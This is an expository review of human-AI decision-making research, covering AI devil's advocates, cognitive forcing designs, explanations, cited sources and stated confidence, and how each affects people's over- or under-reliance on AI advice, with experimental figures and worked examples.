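When a group makes a decision, one member may know something relevant but never mention it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 138 groups of three people, who discussed in an online chat which of three candidates to hire for a university post. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so they had to combine what they knew to identify the best one.

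In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without seeing the facts about the candidates. After each new message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it sent that kind of message, either to the whole group or privately to one member.

| Help from the AI | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate |
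|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) |

This is a large improvement, but we can't tell how much of it came from the devil's advocate. Most participants received devil's advocate messages, but nearly all of them also received summaries, and Córdova and colleagues did not test any of the three kinds of message alone. Their devil's advocate also proposed another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing, which makes it closer to what Cosier calls dialectical inquiry.

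The measure of success may also exaggerate the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI as without it, so some groups may have succeeded because the third member joined a majority that was already right.

Information sharing improved less than the votes did. Between them, the members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 of these on average, compared with 1.9 when the AI wrote privately and 2.3 when it wrote to everyone. Only the increase from 1.7 to 2.3 was statistically significant.

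#### When one member has less power

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI challenged the majority after every eight messages, usually with a question. With the AI, members found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied.

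In the other version, the junior could also send an objection to the AI privately. The AI reworded it and posted it among its own counterarguments, so the seniors couldn't tell who had written it. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Hiding the author protects a junior from retaliation but also lets the seniors dismiss a colleague's real objection as another automatic message.

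In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant whose group discussion included an AI devil's advocate said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to decide without AI and save the energy. These comments describe how people felt, and a pleasant discussion can still end in a bad decision. The paper also proposes a hypothetical model in which a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions and makes groups want more of it, while too much wears them out.

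### When two parts of an adviser agree

An AI adviser can also show users where its own judgements disagree, without anyone being assigned to argue the other side. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 judged each car once from the photographs, once from details such as its mileage, and once from everything together. All participants saw the overall judgement, and half also saw the other two. Some participants also saw explanations.

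Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two partial judgements agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 75% accuracy.

| The two partial judgements | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
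|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Disagreed, and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% | 63.7% |

When participants saw that the two judgements agreed, they followed more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They made more correct decisions only because most of the advice was right. When they saw a disagreement, they behaved much as they did when the disagreement was hidden.

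Participants treated agreement between the AI's two judgements as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its errors. If a baker asks an AI to judge a lease from a map and then from her accounts, two favourable answers may rest on the same mistaken assumption about her customers.

Ignoring the disagreement did no harm in this experiment, because the advice was equally accurate whether or not the parts disagreed. In many real systems, though, disagreement predicts errors. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to treat disagreement as a warning, because participants never found out which of their decisions were right.

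Participants overruled the advice too often. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.4. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, they needed a ratio above 3 to do better than accepting all of it. Even the best-performing group, which saw both the partial judgements and the explanations, decided correctly only 66.9% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial judgements only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. They have not tested this. Users who knew how the system worked could also infer that the judgements agreed whenever they were hidden, and might find that as reassuring as seeing them agree.

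### Dissent as a performance

People may dismiss a devil's advocate because they know it was assigned to object. *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?* quotes the summary of an experiment that compared a devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. The real dissenter led people to think more originally, consider the opposite position and change their minds more, while the devil's advocate led people to find more support for what they already believed.

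In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a researcher who studies dissent argues that real disagreement makes people search more widely, even when the dissenter is wrong. On this view, organisations use a devil's advocate because they want the benefits of dissent without the conflict. An AI instructed to object seems open to the same criticism, and a user can close its message without offending anyone.

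But people don't always dismiss an assigned critic, since Schwenk's devil's advocate did weaken the expert report's influence. The second AI always objects, so the baker can rightly disregard the fact that it did. She should still consider its argument, because she can check for herself whether her regulars live near the new shop.

It is better to tell the baker that the AI was told to object, and to give her objections she can check. Hiding the instruction could make the objections seem more sincere, but it would deceive her and encourage her to treat every objection as a sign that the AI had found a real fault.

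### Losing right answers

A persuasive critic can also talk users out of good decisions. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot argued well enough for the worse of two funds to steer many people toward it. Under-reliance increased in *Beyond Recommender* and in Le and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the risk is real even when the designers mean to help.

Le and colleagues' participants still became more accurate overall, so losing some right answers can be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI's advice to sign a lease is right 75% of the time, and signing a bad lease costs the baker as much as missing a good one, a critic has to put her off bad leases at more than three times the rate it puts her off good ones. If a bad lease costs her 60,000 euros and missing a good one costs her 20,000 euros, the rate for bad leases only has to be higher than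 the rate for good ones.

A devil's advocate therefore makes more sense for a baker's decision about a long lease than for the weekly flour order, where ordering too much costs about the same as ordering too little and the AI is usually right. Showing the case for both sides may also help, because the baker can then weigh a clever objection against the arguments on the other side.

### Relying on the critic

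A user who stops checking the recommendation because an AI critic will do it has only moved her reliance from one AI to another. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could get used to an AI that organises their discussions and lose the ability to manage without it. They have no data on this because their groups were made up of strangers who met only once.

The closest evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, whose participants caught fewer errors when they could see that the two parts of the adviser agreed. A devil's advocate that raises no serious objections may reassure people in the same way. If its only criticism is of the colour of the baker's new shopfront, she may conclude that the rest of the plan is sound, even though the AI has no information about where her customers live.

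Some evidence suggests that practice with structured disagreement helps people. Schweiger and colleagues found that managers made better decisions as they gained experience with the methods they were using. But those managers did the arguing themselves, and people get less practice when an AI supplies every objection. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving people an AI devil's advocate for several months, taking it away, and seeing whether they still raise objections of their own.

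## Making users think before they accept the advice

An interface can also make it harder for users to skip thinking for themselves, rather than giving them objections as a devil's advocate does. Cognitive forcing adds a step that users must take before they can see or accept the advice, such as giving their own answer first. The step contains no argument against the advice, so it can't mislead users the way a persuasive critic can, but it may still lead them to reject correct answers.

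The idea comes from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that doctors who misdiagnose a patient often know enough to get the diagnosis right but put the facts together badly. Suppose a doctor has seen ten patients with heartburn this week, and an eleventh arrives with chest pain. A course on common errors of judgement would help her only if she remembered it at that moment. A forcing step comes when she makes the decision. It might be a checklist, a pause before she confirms the diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out one alternative, such as a heart attack. The paper also cites research showing that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

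They expected the same approach to work for AI advice. They thought people seldom examine each recommendation and instead follow a general rule such as "it's usually right". An explanation doesn't help someone who never reads it closely, so the interface has to give users a reason to start thinking.

### What the user sees

Suppose the clerk's assistant again labels doubtful emails genuine or fraudulent. In an answer-first design, the clerk chooses a label herself, then sees the assistant's and may change her mind. In a waiting design, she sees a message for 30 seconds saying that the assistant is still working. The designer hopes she will form an opinion in the meantime, but she could look at her phone instead. In an on-demand design, she sees the assistant's label only if she clicks a button, so she may decide without it.

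A partial explanation shows the user the label but only some of the reasoning. The assistant might highlight the sender's address and leave her to notice that two letters are swapped. For a longer job, such as updating a supplier's records and paying the invoice, the assistant can show her a plan and make her answer a question about it before it continues.

Since most reliance experiments also collect a first answer, they may understate over-reliance in everyday use, where people usually see the advice straight away.

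*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* criticizes cognitive forcing because users still get an explanation only for the machine's decision. After waiting 30 seconds, the clerk sees reasons for "fraudulent" but none for "genuine", so she has to think of those herself.

### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates.

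The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two randomly assigned designs, with 12 scored meals in each. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Another version had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
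| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right one, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

With cognitive forcing, people accepted a wrong ingredient from the AI a quarter less often, but when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not reliably differ between forcing and showing the advice immediately. Both groups chose the right ingredient less often than the AI did.

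Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people rejected correct advice, but their table allows an estimate. People who saw the advice at once chose the right ingredient in 56% of all meals but only 8% of those the AI got wrong, so they must have chosen correctly in about 72% of the meals the AI got right. The same calculation gives about 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore raised accuracy by roughly 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

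#### Who benefited and who objected

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They did not find the task harder. They trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, but both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose a design by its user ratings could therefore end up with one that leads people to accept more wrong advice.

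Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to divide participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more got the complete decision right 2% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 11% of the time with forcing. For the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, since the first group already did better overall.

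The evidence that forcing designs widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't is weaker than it looks, because a reliable improvement in one group and an unreliable one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points. The groups differed more clearly in their opinions, with people who enjoy effortful thinking trusting and liking the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated the two about the same. The people who gained most might therefore be the first to turn the feature off.

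The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first, waiting or asking works best.

### Holding back part of the explanation

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

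People who saw a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but people who saw the full explanation accepted the fewest. Leaving out part of the explanation was meant to make people think more, but on these tasks the missing part evidently helped them more than any extra thinking did.

A likely reason is that a full explanation makes an error easier to find. Suppose the AI suggests a path of length 14 when there is one of length 12. A user can compare the paths at a glance if the explanation gives every total, but she has to add up any that are missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so the extra arithmetic could lead some to give up checking. Holding back part of the explanation might do more good in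 a task where the full version merely sounded convincing.

Difficulty also mattered. In the workshop paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) recalls that participants worked through the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If that is typical, cognitive forcing helps users least when they feel unable to solve the problem, which is also when they are least likely to notice an error on their own.

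### Advice at once or after a first answer

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public in Germany to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, a task similar to a border guard comparing a traveller with a passport photograph. The AI that helped them was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

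In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half, where they requested it 27% of the time. They followed advice more often when they requested it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed out on many of its right answers. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

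In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for about one pair in eight, and on those pairs they followed the advice less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people requested the score when they already doubted the advice. Seeing the score didn't remove their doubts, and overall accuracy again did not improve.

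The third experiment tested a stricter design with 86 participants, who first gave their own answer. If the AI's answer differed, they were shown it and decided again; otherwise they never saw it. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Outcome per 1,000 pairs | Advice at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
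| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 19 |
| Correct | 923 | 932 |

The AI was wrong on 75 of every 1,000 pairs. People who saw its answer at once accepted 28% of its wrong advice and rejected 6% of its right advice. With the answer-first design, these figures seem to fall to 12% and 4%. But on another 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake, so the system showed nothing.

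If we count those pairs, 38% of the AI's mistakes reached the final decision when people answered first, compared with 28% when they saw the advice at once. The apparent fall in over-reliance is therefore misleading. Some people who accepted wrong advice shown at once would have made the same mistake alone, and the answer-first design counts these cases separately. People who saw the advice at once were reliably more accurate on the pairs the AI got wrong, and people who answered first were reliably more accurate on the pairs it got right. Total accuracy did not differ reliably (93.2% for answering first and 92.3% for advice at once).

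The participants handled disagreements with the AI fairly well. They kept their right answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and their wrong answer 41% of the time when it rightly contradicted them, so they rejected wrong advice at 2.1 times the rate of right advice. Because the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements, the override condition required a ratio of 1.8 for them to do better than accepting its answer every time. Their final accuracy was therefore slightly above the AI's 92.5%, although the margin is too small to rely on.

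### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied long pieces of writing rather than single answers. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

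Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. One group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A third had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth did both tasks. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted a missed error as over-reliance and an objection to a sound plan as under-reliance.

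People who were asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who were asked what would happen if a step failed missed the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed" without being asked a question. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how often they rejected sound plans. In overall accuracy, the assumptions group again reliably beat only the failed-step group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their raw results favour it over the other question but don't establish that it works better than asking no question.

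A second analysis in the same paper, which allows for differences between participants and tasks, complicates even this. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the question about assumptions as with clicking "Proceed". The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors. Both reversals would make sense if it had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case it would support asking about assumptions. That is only a guess, and the experiment is weak evidence in either direction until someone resolves the conflict.

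The questions also came after participants had read and judged the finished draft, so the experiment tested a forced second look. It did not test the main reason to review a plan, which is to stop a mistake before the system acts on it. For example, a clerk who notices that a plan would change a supplier's bank details can cancel it before any money leaves the account.

Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not reliably reduce errors. As in the meal experiment, participants' ratings were a poor measure of how well a design worked.

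*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a gentler design, an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. Four students tested it while thinking aloud, and their comments suggest that it made them more aware of what they were reusing. That may be enough for a writer who wants to keep her own style, but she can't judge from the similarity whether the AI's text is wrong.

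### What the extra step costs

If the clerk handles 100 doubtful emails a day, a 30-second wait for each adds 50 minutes, which costs her employer 20 euros at the earlier rate of 2 euros per five minutes. De Jong points out that people often adopt AI to work faster, and that many workplaces measure speed or output. If a rival product gives the same advice without the delay, an employer has a reason to switch.

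The delay is hardest to justify for an expert who can already judge the advice critically. A beginner may benefit more, because working without the answer gives her practice. But the benefit disappears if people stop taking the step seriously. De Jong expects this to happen, just as people learn to dismiss warnings automatically. After a few weeks, the clerk might click "genuine" on every email just to reveal the assistant's label.

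Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, when the step is still new to users. The meal experiment, for example, took participants 15 minutes on average. De Jong also worries that the prompts could keep working but people could come to depend on them. A clerk who thinks critically only when the software prompts her to may stop doing so when her employer changes the software.

Another drawback may be anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers. Seeing the advice immediately can anchor people to the AI's answer, while answering first can anchor them to their own. In a study by Kokje and colleagues, participants kept a wrong first answer in 41% of the cases where the AI correctly disagreed with them. They were also less confident when they correctly switched to the AI's answer than when they correctly kept their own.

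This doesn't prove anchoring, because the people who disagreed with correct advice may have found those faces misleading. If answering first had made people much more stubborn, they should have rejected correct advice more often than people who saw it immediately, but they rejected it less often. This suggests that any anchoring effect was limited.

Users can also avoid the tool altogether, as many players did with ADGAME, although it didn't make them think first. The evidence that being made to think irritates users is mixed. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed complained that the question about a failed step "interrupted my thought process", but most of the others preferred some kind of question to none. However, the participants were paid to take part and had no deadline or faster program to switch to.

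### Adding the step only where it pays

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Rough estimates from the meal experiment suggest that it leads users to correct another 19% of the wrong advice, but also to make mistakes in another 5% of the cases where the advice is right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, cognitive forcing helps only when more than about 21% of the advice is wrong. The AI in that experiment was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, which fits the small and unreliable change in accuracy.

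Suppose the clerk's assistant is wrong on 50 of 1,000 emails, and the step affects her in the same way. Suppose also that the assistant can flag 100 emails as uncertain, and that these include 30 of the 50 it gets wrong.

| Where the clerk has to think first | Wrong advice she corrects | Right advice she spoils | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 emails | 9.5 | 47.5 | −38 |
| The 100 flagged emails | 5.7 | 3.5 | +2.2 |

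Adding the step everywhere would do considerable harm, but adding it only to the flagged emails helps slightly. If the step takes 30 seconds each time, 2.2 extra correct decisions cost 20 euros of her time, or about 9 euros each. That is worth paying for invoices of 400 euros but not for newsletters.

Choosing the right cases therefore requires information about the stakes as well as the chance of error. The stakes are sometimes easy to judge, since the amount is usually on the invoice. A firm could require a first answer for every invoice above 1,000 euros without estimating the assistant's accuracy. But the amount can be a poor guide, because an unpaid bill of 50 euros matters a great deal if it causes the firm to lose its internet connection.

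Estimating the chance of error is harder, because the assistant's uncertainty has to rise when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, the 20 errors it makes confidently would still reach the clerk without the extra step. She might even check those emails less than before if she learns that the extra step appears only when something may be wrong.

Whether the system makes users think should also depend on whether they are likely to do better than the assistant. An email that confuses the assistant may also confuse the clerk, and then making her think takes time without correcting anything. Buçinca and colleagues therefore want the system to adapt to how much a user enjoys effortful thinking, as well as to the AI's uncertainty. De Jong objects that such a system has to assess users' competence, which takes away some of a professional's control over her own development. An experienced accountant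 may resent software that treats her as needing supervision. De Jong leaves open whether the system, the employer or the professional should make that decision.

Kokje and colleagues' answer-first design needs none of this information, because users look again only when their first answer differs from the AI's. Participants had to reconsider only about 15% of the pairs, but they had to give a first answer for every pair, and they got no second look when they and the AI made the same mistake. A system could catch some of those shared mistakes by also prompting a second look when the user agrees with the AI but the AI's confidence is low.

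## Explanations, sources and statements of doubt

A prompt to think again helps the clerk only if she can then find evidence of whether the label is right. An assistant can decline to answer, or it can add reasons, links to documents, a statement of how sure it is, or a warning that it makes mistakes. These additions help her only if they differ between right and wrong advice, or lead her to evidence that shows whether the advice is right.

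Suppose an AI assistant labels an email genuine and explains that the attached invoice follows the supplier's usual format. It would probably say the same about a careful forgery, so the explanation does little to help the user judge the email. If it instead says that the bank account matches the one on the March invoice, the user can open that invoice and check.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help users find faulty steps in the reasoning, but it can persuade them without making the answer easier to check.

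Early experiments gave mixed results on whether explanations reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues then found, using mazes, that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the advice easier to check, as the cost-benefit rule would predict. Suppose an AI recommends exit B of a large maze. A user with no explanation has to solve the maze to check this. If the explanation draws the route, she only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. If it is a paragraph praising exit B, she still has to solve the maze.

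Language models usually add a paragraph of supporting details to their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such paragraphs by giving 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers appeared alone, and others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

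| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct, AI right 50% of the time | Correct, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer was often the tempting one. Like Shaw and Nave, they didn't record people's answers before showing them the AI's, so these rates overstate the AI's influence.

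Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. But more over-reliance doesn't always mean worse decisions. People with explanations got slightly more questions right, because they accepted 11 percentage points more of the right answers and only about 5 points more of the wrong ones.

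#### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

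These contradictions arose by accident in three questions, whose wrong answers may have been less tempting for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong. People still accepted about seven in ten of the answers with contradictory explanations, although they could have noticed the problem with simple arithmetic or careful reading.

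#### Explanations that misstate the reasoning

A consistent explanation may still misrepresent how the AI reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes how sensible an explanation seems to people (plausibility) from how closely it reflects what the model computed (faithfulness).

Suppose the assistant labels an email fraudulent because it is in Polish, but gives an unusual amount as the reason. The clerk can check the amount, find that it is normal and overrule the label, so the unfaithful explanation does no harm for this one email. But she won't discover that the assistant flags emails for being in Polish, so she can't predict which others it will mislabel.

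### Sources and evidence

A source lets the user compare the AI's answer with something the AI didn't write. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. That rise alone may be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the source may not account for the whole difference.

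These sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that they were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. An earlier study they cite found that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources or make statements that their sources don't support. A bad source can make an error more convincing. If the assistant confirms a supplier's new bank details by linking to a website that the fraudster built, the clerk who checks the link will be more confident that the details are right.

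#### Evidence in the same window

Opening a link takes effort, and people open more evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it takes to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents each verdict was based on without leaving the page, and some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

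| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Easier access to the evidence probably helped, but the task may have helped too, since people who have agreed to check facts have more reason to read than people answering a quiz.

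Participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, less than half the rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But they could reject a verdict without naming the right answer, which makes rejection easier. They also all had the documents, so this experiment doesn't show how much having them reduced over-reliance.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the explanations made no reliable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They take this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. However, people who saw an explanation of the verdict used 4.0 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts than people who saw none. Kim and colleagues found an increase of 4.6 points. With about 70 people in each group, Warren and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

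Explanations replaced some of the reading. This saves time if the AI quotes the documents fairly, but the AI could quote only the passages that favour its verdict. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although Warren and colleagues had removed all the sources' names.

### Stated confidence and doubt

An assistant can also state how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. For example, 90% of the labels that a calibrated assistant gives with 90% confidence are correct.

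| Assistant | Stated confidence | Emails | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 100 | 82 |
| B | 82% | 100 | 82 |
| C | 90% | 80 | 72 |
| C | 50% | 20 | 10 |

Assistant A is overconfident. Assistant B is calibrated, but it reports the same confidence figure for every email, so the clerk can't tell which ones to check. Assistant C is calibrated and separates safer labels from riskier ones. If she checks the 20 emails with C's lowest confidence figures, she will see 10 of its 18 errors. If she checks 20 of B's emails at random, she can expect to see only three or four errors.

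Calibrated confidence also gives her the probability of error she needs for the cost-benefit rule. If C labels an invoice genuine with 90% confidence, a two-euro phone call that always exposes a fake is worth making when the invoice is for more than 20 euros. At 50% confidence, the call is worth making for invoices above 4 euros.

People respond to confidence even when it carries no information. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The certainty percentages were also easy to misread. For example, the AI judged the windmill claim false with 31% certainty. That figure came from entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, but a reader could mistake it for the chance that the verdict was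 right and conclude that the claim was probably true.

#### Doubt in words

Chatbots more often express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
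| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which would fit 25 responses for each phrase, so the differences between neighbouring phrases may be due to chance. The difference between the first and last phrases is too large to be chance. A model that always writes "I am certain" will therefore lead users to accept many of its errors, while one that writes "I'm not sure" too readily will lead them to discard good answers. If the model's unsure answers are right 60% of the time, a user who would be right 40% of the time alone will make more mistakes by ignoring them.

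An earlier experiment, by Kim and other colleagues in 2024, tested expressions of doubt in an AI search engine that answered medical questions. According to Warren and colleagues, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced over-reliance. But participants opened the links only about 7% of the time, so most had no further evidence about whether a particular answer was wrong. They may simply have trusted the uncertain answers less.

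### General warnings

A notice that the AI can make mistakes appears beside both right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to tell which are wrong. It can help only if it prompts users to check an answer and they have a way to do so.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer to the people they serve. It found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies examined. In one study, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice to a similar extent with and without a warning that it can make mistakes. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

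Warnings may fail because users ignore them, doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error, and it is hard to find out which. All 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review examined reliance, but the review lists only six as examining whether people checked the answer and two as examining whether they doubted it. Few studies examine organisations' own chatbots in real use, so most of this evidence comes from experiments with similar tasks.

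More specific warnings look more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. With a note that the assistant often misses changes of bank details, the clerk would know which emails to check and what to look for. But her employer would first have to find out where the assistant fails, and the note would go out of date when the developer changed the model.

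### A comparison of three designs

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave a first answer, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

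One group saw the advice alone. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had given the lowest probabilities, with a darker colour for those below about 37%. The fourth group saw advice that left the answer implicit. On the LSAT questions, it gave reasons for one option without naming it, and for the jars it left out the last step of the calculation.

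The table shows results for the LSAT questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is Bo and colleagues' main measure of appropriate reliance, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

| Design | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
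| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

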